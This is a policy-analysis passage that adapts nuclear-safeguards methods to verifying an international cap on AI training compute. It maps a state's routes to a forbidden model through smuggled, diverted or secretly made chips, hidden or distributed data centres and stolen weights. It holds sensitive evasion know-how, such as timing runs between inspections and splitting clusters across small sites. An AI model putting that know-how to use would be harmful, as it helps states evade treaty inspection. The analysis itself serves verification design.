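With monthly visits, which would match the IAEA's goal for unirradiated plutonium, inspectors would probably detect a 289-day run, since they would have nine chances to notice it. They could completely miss a 29-day run that began the day after a visit. A site the size of Horinger could finish 10²⁶ FLOP in about 28 days, and Colossus 2 could do it over a weekend. Inspectors would therefore need continuous monitoring at the largest declared sites, while occasional searches might be enough to find a hidden run on a much smaller cluster.

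Detection also has to leave time for a response. Daley writes that if inspectors discover a run only after the state has trained and copied the model, their finding gives governments information but comes too late to serve as a warning. A suitable timeliness goal would therefore be the run length minus the time governments need to act. If a run takes 29 days and governments need two weeks to confirm the evidence and respond, inspectors have 15 days to detect it.

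Even a prompt response might not prevent much of the harm. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a state forced to stop halfway would keep a partly trained model. The formula that Ho and colleagues use to relate compute to capability suggests that halving the compute lowers a model's score by about 0.12 points. The best models' scores rise by about 0.55 points a year, so the state would lose only about two and a half months of progress. A real half-finished model would probably be somewhat worse than this estimate, because developers plan the last part of training around the full length of the run. Inspectors should still aim to detect a run early, not merely before it finishes.

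The time needed to prepare can add to the warning. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and analysts might notice the construction. But this extra warning is available only on paths that require building something large. A company with a lawful data centre could start a forbidden run on chips it already had.

Further training of a downloaded model gives the least warning. A run of 10²³ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for further training, would take about 29 days on 100 chips and less than three days on 1,000. Most verification research considers much larger runs. Baker and colleagues, for example, cover activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 40 times that limit.

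### How soon a ranking expires

These changes affect how long analysts can rely on a ranking of paths. Suppose a state's quickest path takes 120 days and its next quickest is a secret training run that takes 289 days on 10,000 chips. The training path will become the quicker one when better methods have reduced the compute it needs by a factor of 2.4. If L is the length of the run and M is the length of the path ahead of it, the time until they change places is:

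t = T × log₂(L / M)

The order changes after about eleven and a half months with Tadepalli's nine-month halving time, and after less than five months with Epoch AI's tenfold annual fall. Both figures assume that the faster path stays at 120 days and the state's chips do not improve. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so a state with a fixed budget could shorten the run sooner.

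A yearly review could therefore miss a change in the order of the paths. Reviews every three or four months would be safer at the faster rate, though the right interval also depends on how close together the leading paths are. The IAEA's time classes would not help much, because its near-term class covers everything up to two years, which would include almost every run in the table. An AI inspectorate would need classes measured in weeks and months.

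As in the nuclear scoring method, detection targets would go out of date more slowly than path rankings. If a path half as attractive as the best one became equally attractive, its detection target would rise only from 82% to 90%. Inspection schedules are much more sensitive to change. If the compute needed fell tenfold in a year, the 289-day run would take 29 days, and monthly visits might give inspectors no chance to detect it, where before they had nine.

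Some events, such as the publication of a much more efficient training method, should trigger a review before the next scheduled one. Statistical monitoring could also help. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of AI progress and found that their capability scores could reveal it within two to three months, but the same method gave false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. An alarm would justify another look at the paths, but not an automatic change in the rules.

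### Indexing and revising the threshold

One reply is that a treaty does not need a fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body follow trends in AI and adjust the limits. Daley also thinks the rules would need frequent testing and revision. The treaty could instead include a formula that lowers the limit on a set schedule unless the parties agree otherwise. Governments would then not have to negotiate each reduction, and a party that benefited from delay could not block reductions as easily.

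Indexing only works if the parties can agree on a rate. A limit that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two years at Tadepalli's rate and to 10²⁴ at Epoch AI's, a sixteenfold difference. If the treaty uses the slow rate and the fast one is correct, a state could lawfully build a model with the forbidden capability within those two years, while the opposite error would ban many harmless projects. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to argue for whichever estimate suited them.

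Negotiators could reduce this problem by setting the limit well below the level they fear. The time until a fixed limit stops working is T × log₂(C₀ / limit), where C₀ is the compute a dangerous model needs at the start. If C₀ is 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁴, the limit lasts about five years at the slow rate and two years at the fast one. This is a good argument for a strict initial limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose, although a stricter limit would also ban a larger number of useful models from the start.

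Lowering the limit also brings more places under inspection. Inspectors could reasonably ignore a cluster of 1,000 chips when the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, because the cluster would need almost eight years to reach it. The same cluster could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Models that were legal when their developers trained them would also exceed the new limit, and the treaty would have to specify whether their owners could keep using them.

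Barnett thinks that governments trying to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research, to slow the decline in the compute needed for dangerous training. Without such restrictions, this training might eventually be possible on a single consumer graphics card. A card that performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second could complete about 10²¹ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement would fall to 10²¹ FLOP in about five years at Epoch AI's rate and about twelve at Tadepalli's, if the trends continued that long.

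## Mapping the routes to a dangerous AI system

Analysts need a graph of a state's routes to a forbidden AI system before they can rank them, like the graph in the INMM article on nuclear material. The graph described here is new. It takes its structure from the nuclear method and most of its nodes from research on AI governance.

### Six nodes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) divides what governments should secure into inputs (AI chips and research ideas) and outputs (model weights and AI systems). Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, name compute, data and algorithms as the crucial inputs. Together the two lists supply five nodes. The sixth is a working cluster, which needs its own node because a state with 10,000 chips in crates cannot train anything until it installs, powers and connects them.

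| Node | How a state could obtain it |
|---|---|
| Chips | Buy them lawfully, divert them, smuggle them or make them secretly |
| Working cluster | Install chips at a secret site, or misuse a declared cluster |
| Training data | Collect it, or copy another developer's |
| Training methods | Use published ones, develop new ones or obtain another developer's secrets |
| Pretrained weights | Train them, using a cluster, data and methods together; or steal or download an existing model |
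| System with the restricted capability | Adapt pretrained weights through further training, tools or extra computing at the time of use |

People are not a separate node, because recruiting them mostly gives a state knowledge of training methods. The last node is the end point, and its exact definition depends on the agreement. A state may complete the path at once by copying a model that already has the restricted capability. But if the agreement forbids only running such a model, the state also needs enough hardware to run it.

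### Five kinds of edge

All four nuclear edge types have counterparts in AI. The graph also needs a fifth type for steps that no rule forbids.

| Edge type | Nuclear example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Remove fuel from a declared plant | Remove chips from a declared data centre |
| Misuse | Make unreported plutonium in a declared reactor | Use a declared cluster for an unreported training run |
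| Undeclared import | Secretly obtain enriched uranium abroad | Smuggle chips, or steal a foreign company's weights |
| Clandestine processing | Enrich uranium at a secret plant | Train a model in a hidden data centre, or make chips in a hidden factory |
| Lawful acquisition | Use a military plant that no agreement restricts | Download an open-weight model, buy chips or read published research |

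The permitted military steps in the Ispra exercise are a precedent for the fifth type, but they mattered only for nuclear-armed states. In AI, nearly every path would include permitted steps, because few agreements would forbid collecting text or reading research papers.

Copying model weights does not fit the nuclear categories well. If a government secretly copies a model from a declared site in its own country, the step resembles diversion, but the original file stays in place, so inspectors who compared the site's records with its stock would find nothing missing.

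Existing AI verification schemes do not cover all five of these types. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the task into preventing monitored facilities from breaking the rules, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of new chips, and finding hidden capacity. These cover most of the hardware routes in the table, but not stolen or downloaded weights. Baker and colleagues, who adapted their verification goals from an IAEA framework, also chose to account for compute, because chips are more specialised than electricity and take up more space than data or algorithms.

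Analysts might leave out the edge for a secret frontier AI chip factory for now, because nobody can currently build one, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The nuclear method keeps the secret-plant edges for every state, but that caution makes less sense for a plant that no state could hide. Analysts would have to restore the edge if simpler chips became good enough for dangerous training.

### Training needs several inputs at once

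A nuclear path follows one stock of material as it changes form. The state also needs equipment and skilled staff, but experts account for these when they grade each step. Training a model is harder to map this way because chips do not turn into weights. The state must combine a cluster, data and methods, and it still has all three when the training run ends.

Inspectors need to see stealing a training method and developing one as separate steps, because they take different amounts of time and leave different signs. Analysts could keep the graph simple by treating data and methods as part of the difficulty of training, as they do with nuclear equipment, but this would hide the different ways of getting each input.

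Consider a graph with four nodes: cluster, data, methods and weights. An arrow runs from each of the first three to the fourth, and every path begins at "Origin", as in the nuclear graph. A search for single chains finds three:

- Origin → cluster → weights
- Origin → data → weights
- Origin → methods → weights

None of these would work, because each leaves out two necessary inputs, but the program would still score them. If data is the easiest input to get, the chain through data would rank first, and the state's "best path" would be to train a model without a computer. Every other path's detection target depends on the best path, so those targets would be distorted too.

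The chains also give the wrong chance of detection. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing the state acquire the cluster, no chance of noticing it acquire data or methods, and a 50% chance of noticing the training run. The chain through data gives a 50% chance of detection. A real attempt would also require the cluster, so the chance is 75% if the two detections are independent.

One fix is to let each node represent everything the state holds so far, such as "cluster and data". A chain search would then find only workable paths, but it would list the same three acquisitions in six different orders, and five acquisitions in 120.

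An "and/or" graph avoids this repetition. Computer security researchers use such graphs, called attack trees, to work out how someone could break into a system. An "and" gate requires all the steps below it, and an "or" gate requires at least one. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of a thief who can get a PIN code either by stealing the notebook that contains it or by intercepting transactions and breaking their weak encryption. An attack is a set of steps, and it is minimal if removing any step would make it fail. The example has two minimal attacks, one using the notebook alone and one combining the other two steps.

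The rule for pretrained weights has the same form:

weights = (cluster AND data AND methods) OR stolen model OR downloaded model

The table of nodes lists five ways to get a cluster: four sources of chips for a secret site, plus misuse of a declared cluster. There are two ways to get data and three to get methods. This makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 ways to train the weights, and stealing or downloading them adds two more, for a total of 32. A chain search would find only 12 paths, and ten of them would be missing inputs.

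*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used AND and OR gates to show how events and conditions could combine to cause an AI catastrophe. It did not show what a state would have to acquire.

### Calculating with an and/or graph

The new graph changes how path times are calculated as well as the list of paths. A state can gather its inputs in parallel, so preparation takes as long as the slowest input. If the cluster takes 12 months, the methods six and the data three, a one-month training run can finish after 13 months, rather than the 22 months found by adding all four times.

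Some steps also serve more than one purpose. The state might use the same cluster to train the weights and then to adapt them, and a simple calculation that works up from the bottom of the graph would count the cluster's cost twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that this does not matter for measures that stay the same when a step is counted again, such as the skill required for the hardest step. Grading difficulty this way would also avoid the problem of adding it up across steps.

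For other measures, the calculation can become very slow on large graphs. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a minimal attack is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. This is unlikely to be a problem for AI analysts soon, because a graph with 20 basic steps has about a million combinations, and a computer can check them all.

Chips need another kind of rule, because a state can combine supplies from several routes. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) describes a gate that opens when at least k of N events occur. If a state needs 10,000 chips and each of four routes can supply 4,000, any three routes are enough. If the routes supply different amounts, analysts can add up the chips from each route instead.

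The chips might not have to be in one place. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could combine unreported computing at declared data centres with computing at hidden ones. They suggest halving the threshold whenever the analysis splits one verification goal into two, so that two violations just below the halved threshold could not add up to a forbidden run.

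All 30 training paths in the graph require all three inputs, so inspectors can block every one of them by denying the state any single input. To deny it a training cluster, however, they would have to close all five routes to one. Harack and colleagues argue that strict control of even one stage of AI development can be useful, and that compute is the easiest input to control because it is physical. Controlling training clusters would not stop a state from stealing or downloading a model, although the state would still need some hardware to run it.

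### When one input replaces another

An "and" gate treats each input as something a state either has or lacks. In practice the amounts matter, and more of one input can make up for less of another. For a training run of a given capability, the trade-off is roughly:

number of chips × days of training × efficiency of methods = a fixed total

The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example takes 10,000 chips about 289 days. With methods five times as efficient, 2,000 chips could finish the run in the same time, or 10,000 chips could finish it in 58 days. A state that struggles to smuggle chips might therefore try to recruit another developer's researchers instead.

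Nuclear programmes can also substitute one input for another. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) notes that a state can make centrifuge rotors from either maraging steel, a very strong alloy, or carbon fibre. But choosing carbon fibre does not reduce the amount of uranium the state needs, whereas a better training method reduces the number of chips needed for AI.

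This undermines a ranking built on fixed weights. In the nuclear scoring method, each step has the same weight whatever else the state has done, so an extra step can never make a path more attractive. Suppose smuggling 10,000 chips has a weight of 2.67 and stealing a better training method has a weight of 1. With fixed weights, the theft raises the total to 3.67 and looks like wasted effort. But if the state needs only 2,000 chips with the stolen method, and smuggling those has a weight of 1.33, the total falls to 2.33, making the path with the theft more attractive than smuggling alone.

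Analysts could correct this by splitting the cluster node by size. One "and" gate would combine a large cluster with published methods, and another would combine a small cluster with secret methods. Doing this for every input would quickly increase the number of nodes, so it may be simpler to calculate the number of chips required separately for each combination of methods and time.

The most powerful substitute is a finished model. A state that steals one does not need the data, methods or large cluster used to train it, and Barnett estimates that a few chips might be enough to run it. A path with so few steps would probably rank near the top, as the secret import of weapons-usable uranium did in the nuclear case study. A stolen model that falls short of the restricted capability would help less, because the state would have to train it further.

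Substitution also means that one event can change many paths at once. A newly published method can shorten every training path. If inspectors stop chip smuggling, better methods and stolen models become more valuable to the state. After such changes, analysts would have to recalculate the whole ranking, not just regrade one step.

### A physical model for AI

Analysts would need an AI counterpart to the IAEA's physical model, its catalogue of the nuclear fuel cycle, to build these graphs consistently. According to Reed and Feldman, the nuclear catalogue has a volume for each stage and chapters for the processes within it. Without it, each team might describe the fuel cycle differently. An AI catalogue could have a volume for each node and a chapter for each way of obtaining it. The volume on training data could cover collecting public text, paying experts to write problems, generating examples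 with another model, and copying a rival's data.

Each chapter would list indicators and, like the IAEA, rate them by how specific each is to a process. Baker and colleagues provide a starting point by assessing six resources on how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. The last column of the table gives invented examples of indicators.

| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint | Possible indicator |
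|---|---|---|---|
| High-end chips | Relatively | Relatively large | Shipments to a firm with no declared data centre |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small | A research team that suddenly stops publishing |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small | Bulk orders for expert-written problems |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium | Several specialists leaving for the same unknown employer |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large | A heavy load that stays level day and night |
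| Water | No | Varies | A permit for a large new cooling system |

Most of these signs would be weak on their own. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that cryptocurrency miners, telephone exchanges and buildings with heavy refrigeration also draw steady power. Algorithms, by contrast, are specialised but leave little for an inspector to see.

Besides specificity, Reed and Feldman propose rating how necessary an item is to a process. Maraging steel would score low, because carbon fibre can replace it. One company's AI chip would score low for the same reason, although AI chips as a group would score high. A third rating would mark items that are always of interest, even if they do not identify a particular process. Their example is uranium hexafluoride, which several stages of the fuel cycle use. An unexplained copy of a frontier model's weights would be similar, since a state could run it, train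 it further or use it to train another model.

Reed and Feldman would also organise the catalogue by phase, because the current one concentrates on industrial plants already in operation. A filament-winding machine, for instance, can make centrifuge parts, but inspectors would not expect to find one in an enrichment plant. Early signs such as chip orders, construction and recruitment would matter even more for AI, because a large cluster might finish a forbidden run in days.

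Published work on verification could supply many entries. Harack and colleagues survey ways of checking personnel, chips and electrical infrastructure. Baker and colleagues list which employees would know about each kind of violation. Researchers and cluster managers might notice an unreported run at a known site, while builders, chip suppliers and procurement staff might know about a hidden site. *How to Catch a GPU* compiles measures from eight proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred measures.

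These lists cover hardware best. Six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance, but only two include monitoring where researchers work. Entries on stolen weights and secret training methods would have to come largely from computer security and the developers.

Keeping the catalogue current would be difficult. The IAEA's physical model dates from the late 1990s, and the agency updated only selected volumes in the mid-2000s. An AI catalogue that went ten years without revision would be useless. A complete catalogue could also help states catch up, because a detailed chapter on the most efficient methods would show them how to train a model with fewer chips. The inspectorate could share the indicators widely and restrict the technical details, but analysts would need those details to estimate how many chips each path requires.

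## Routes through chips and data centres

A state that wants to train its own forbidden model needs a working cluster. It could misuse a declared data centre or equip a secret site with chips it has diverted, smuggled or made. The examples below use a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which would take about 289 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

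### Misusing a declared data centre

A government that misuses a declared data centre already has the chips, power, cooling and engineers, so it could start a run almost at once. The limiting step is keeping the run secret from staff and inspectors.

A 10,000-chip run would use a small part of a large developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, based on financial filings, outside analysts' figures and the developers' disclosures about electrical power. The median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million), 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (1.01 to 2.55 million) and 1.19 million for Anthropic (0.84 to 1.72 million). Ten thousand chips would have been 0.6% of OpenAI's total, and a hundred thousand, which could finish the run in a month, would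 have been 6%.

Ordinary work would also help hide a forbidden run. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Inspectors would see many jobs of different sizes, and a forbidden run might look like another series of experiments. The run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a modest amount for a state.

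This route gets easier as data centres grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a developer's fleet quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, a run that would have used 6% of the fleet at the start of the year would use only 1.5% at the end.

But few states have this option. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies like these, so a government might need help from both a data centre's owner and its tenant.

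### Diverting declared chips

In a diversion, the state removes chips from a declared site and installs them elsewhere. Ten thousand chips fill about 1,250 servers, which trucks could move in days. The state also needs a second site with about 10 megawatts (MW) of power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that getting delivered hardware running can take weeks or months.

The limiting step in diverting chips from a declared site is hiding their absence at every count until the run ends. Misusing the chips on site leaves them all in place, so a government that controlled the data centre would probably prefer misuse, unless inspectors were closely monitoring what the chips did.

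Commercial records show what such a gap can look like. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI allowed that none of them may have gone to China. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that US prosecutors linked the company to smuggling in December 2026, apparently for the first time. The week before, Nvidia's chief executive had told a Senate committee that Nvidia struggled to control diversion because chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer".

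Inspectors also have to confirm that each item they count is a working chip. The US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 case in which the defendants allegedly showed auditors thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The charges are unproven.

### Smuggling chips from abroad

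The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there is more evidence about smuggling than about any other route. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first counted the chips mentioned in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, and arrived at a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handled, which gave 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

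The weak point is Epoch AI's assumption that 25% of smuggling becomes known. It based this figure partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Across that range, the first estimate varies eightfold. Epoch AI may also have counted some chips twice, because it treated the Megaspeed case and the March indictment as separate before prosecutors connected them.

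Two earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. The table follows Epoch AI's comparison, which converts all three estimates to H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Median | 90% range |
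|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Number of sellers times volume per seller | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | CNAS's figure, projected forward | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Blend of reported cases and market volume | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. Customs data provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

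Even the lowest of these medians is enough for ten 10,000-chip clusters. The Justice Department alleges that a single company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's table, $510 million is equivalent to roughly 16,000 chips. In another Justice Department case, the defendants allegedly ordered servers in the names of companies in Thailand.

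Smuggled chips cost more than lawful ones, but a state could easily pay the difference. One broker in Epoch AI's list sold 4,800 chips for about $230 million, or about $48,000 each, compared with an original price of about $37,500. At the broker's price, 10,000 chips would cost about $480 million.

A state might find it harder to keep its suppliers secret until the run ended, since one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. But the exposure may come late. The indictment over the spring 2025 shipments became public in March 2026, and a 289-day run that began on 1 June 2025 would have finished the same month. However, officials had suspected the buyer and put its orders on hold long before the charges.

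These figures come from a weakly enforced system. CNAS (2025) reports that the enforcement budget of the US agency responsible for export controls had fallen in real terms, even after the agency took on many more duties in 2022. Selling the restricted chips is also legal inside China. If China joined an agreement, both governments would have to forbid the trade, and inspectors could track chips from the factory. Smuggling would probably become harder, except for a government that was secretly buying the chips itself.

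A state can also use foreign chips without importing them. Current US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power from data centres abroad. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out this rented computing power, and an agreement that tracked only the location of chips would also miss it.

### Making chips in secret

No state can currently hide a factory for frontier AI chips, but a state with a chip industry could hide part of the output of its known factories.

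The main components of an AI chip are logic, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic running. Advanced packaging joins them. According to Epoch AI, the main American chip designers rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC for logic and packaging, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four American designers used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A secret producer would therefore probably run short of memory or packaging before logic.

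Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has this problem. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, based on how many chips each source of memory could support. About 750,000 of the 2026 chips would use a slower kind of memory that China can make in volume. Another 430,000 would depend on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, 240,000 on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 on newly smuggled memory.

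Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei needs at most 20,000 a month to make millions of logic dies. The Decoder reports that Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC despite export controls. Smuggling components and assembling the chips at home is therefore a separate route, which analysts could draw as an "and" gate that needs logic, memory and packaging.

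Huawei's 2026 chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's. That is under 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. Assuming very high production, the Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei at 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Those percentages matter for commercial competition but are misleading for acquisition paths, because a state does not need to match Nvidia to train one forbidden model. Huawei's newest chip has about half the speed of an H100, so a secret cluster would need about 20,000 Huawei chips, or just over 1% of the company's output for 2026. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, they would cost $400 million. Even if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory and its output fell to 1% of Nvidia's 2026 volume, it could still equip more than 20 such clusters a year.

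This route is slow to start. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished AI chip, compared with about three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. But if production is already running, the state only has to leave some chips undeclared, and the limiting step is keeping them out of the factory's records and hidden from its workers. Tom's Hardware also reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated factories whose ownership is unclear, which would make it harder to check that a declaration is complete. This route is barely available to a country without a chip industry.

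### Hiding a data centre

Chips from any of the last three routes need a building, power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* describes what sites of different sizes would look like.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | A building of about 2,000 square metres with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | A building with cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
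| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The largest declared sites are about a hundred times bigger than the first of these. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at New Carlisle in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW. Next are Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas at 824 MW. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. An extra 10 MW is well within this uncertainty, so a declared data centre is one place to hide a secret cluster from outside observers.

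A separate hidden site would be fairly cheap. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the cost of Abilene at $23.4 billion in October 2026, when it had 764,000 H100-equivalents, or about $31,000 each. At that rate, a 10,000-chip site would cost about $310 million, mostly for the chips, although secrecy and small scale would raise the price. Fitting out an existing building for 10 MW would probably take much less time than the roughly two years a giant site needs. The building would therefore be easier for a state to obtain than the chips.

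*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing the larger size would be difficult. It also estimates that about a million chips worldwide might have no traceable owner, and treats this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site. That limit is generous, because one state would have to own all of those chips and put them in one place to reach it.

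Many ordinary data centres are also missing from public surveys. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It focuses on sites of roughly 100 MW or more, so most of the remaining 56% is probably at sites that are unlisted but not secret.

### Spreading a run over many sites

A hidden cluster could be spread across several buildings. Ordinary training requires very fast links because chips exchange updates after every batch of data. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches before the sites combine their changes. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a version called DiLoCo. In tests on small models with eight groups of chips, it performed as well as ordinary training while exchanging about 500 times less data.

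The start-up Prime Intellect used a form of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. The company connected up to 14 machines on three continents over the internet, each with eight H100s. The model processed a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six calculations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

This is about 1/1,700 of the compute used in a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but six times the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start monitoring training. Each machine had eight H100s, half the number at which the treaty would start monitoring hardware. A run can therefore exceed the training threshold even if every machine it uses is below the hardware threshold.

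At the other extreme, Google trained Gemini Ultra, a frontier model, across several data centres in 2023, but the sites were large and linked by Google's own fast network. A secret 10²⁶ FLOP run over dozens of small sites would have to combine the scale of Gemini with the slow connections of INTELLECT-1, and neither project showed that this works. Both projects are old by AI standards, so analysts should treat them as a minimum for what is now possible.

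Memory limits how small the sites can be. With the simplest methods, each site must hold a full copy of the model and the extra numbers needed to train it, which together usually take about 16 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, or the memory of about 200 H100s. The 10,000 chips could occupy 50 sites, each drawing about 0.2 MW, which is no more than many commercial buildings use. Later stages of training can be easier to spread, because separate sites can generate and check the model's practice answers independently. Prime Intellect did this with a larger model, INTELLECT-2, in 2025.

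If the state splits the cluster across fifty sites, it needs more staff, leases and network connections than it would for one, and it gives inspectors more chances to find part of the cluster. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per site, the chance would be 39%.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because spreading chips across sites doesn't change how many a state has. They say that if an agreement banned large training runs, violators would have a strong incentive to distribute them across sites, so inspectors might have to monitor even sites with about 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues also say verifiers must rule out large scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. A state could also combine distributed training with misuse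 by taking a little capacity from each of many declared sites.

### Comparison with enrichment and reprocessing

Chips are more like a centrifuge plant than like uranium. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A plant's total output in these units is the number of machines times their annual output times the number of years, much as the total computation in a training run is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run. It takes about 5,400 units to make one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium. Five thousand early centrifuges, each producing about one unit a year, would need about 13 months.

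The centrifuge plant would be easier to hide. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, so producing this amount in a year would take about 30 kilowatts on average. The 10,000 H100s need more than 300 times as much power, all of which turns into heat that the state has to remove.

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage in other ways. A centrifuge plant is useless without uranium, which inspectors track separately, and it leaves particles that they can collect from surfaces. An AI cluster mainly needs electricity and data, and much of the data is public. Uranium centrifuges also have few other uses, whereas a developer can use AI chips for a forbidden run for a year and then return them to ordinary work, with no physical trace of what they did.

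Reprocessing is harder to move or disguise than chips or data centres. Used reactor fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely behind heavy shielding, and dissolving it releases krypton-85, a gas that can reveal the activity. But the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is difficult to account for, because it is in solution and every measurement has some error. At a commercial plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. Chips can be counted individually, so a count at a cooperative site could be exact, and errors would come mainly from chips that inspectors never saw.

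### Chips sold before an agreement

Epoch AI estimates that chip manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million. If Nvidia sells 23 million more in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, the stock will more than double in a year.

Nobody has a complete list of where these chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies and assigned another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller or unknown owners. These figures are estimates from sales data rather than physical counts. Epoch AI explains that chipmakers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, which may not be the eventual owner.

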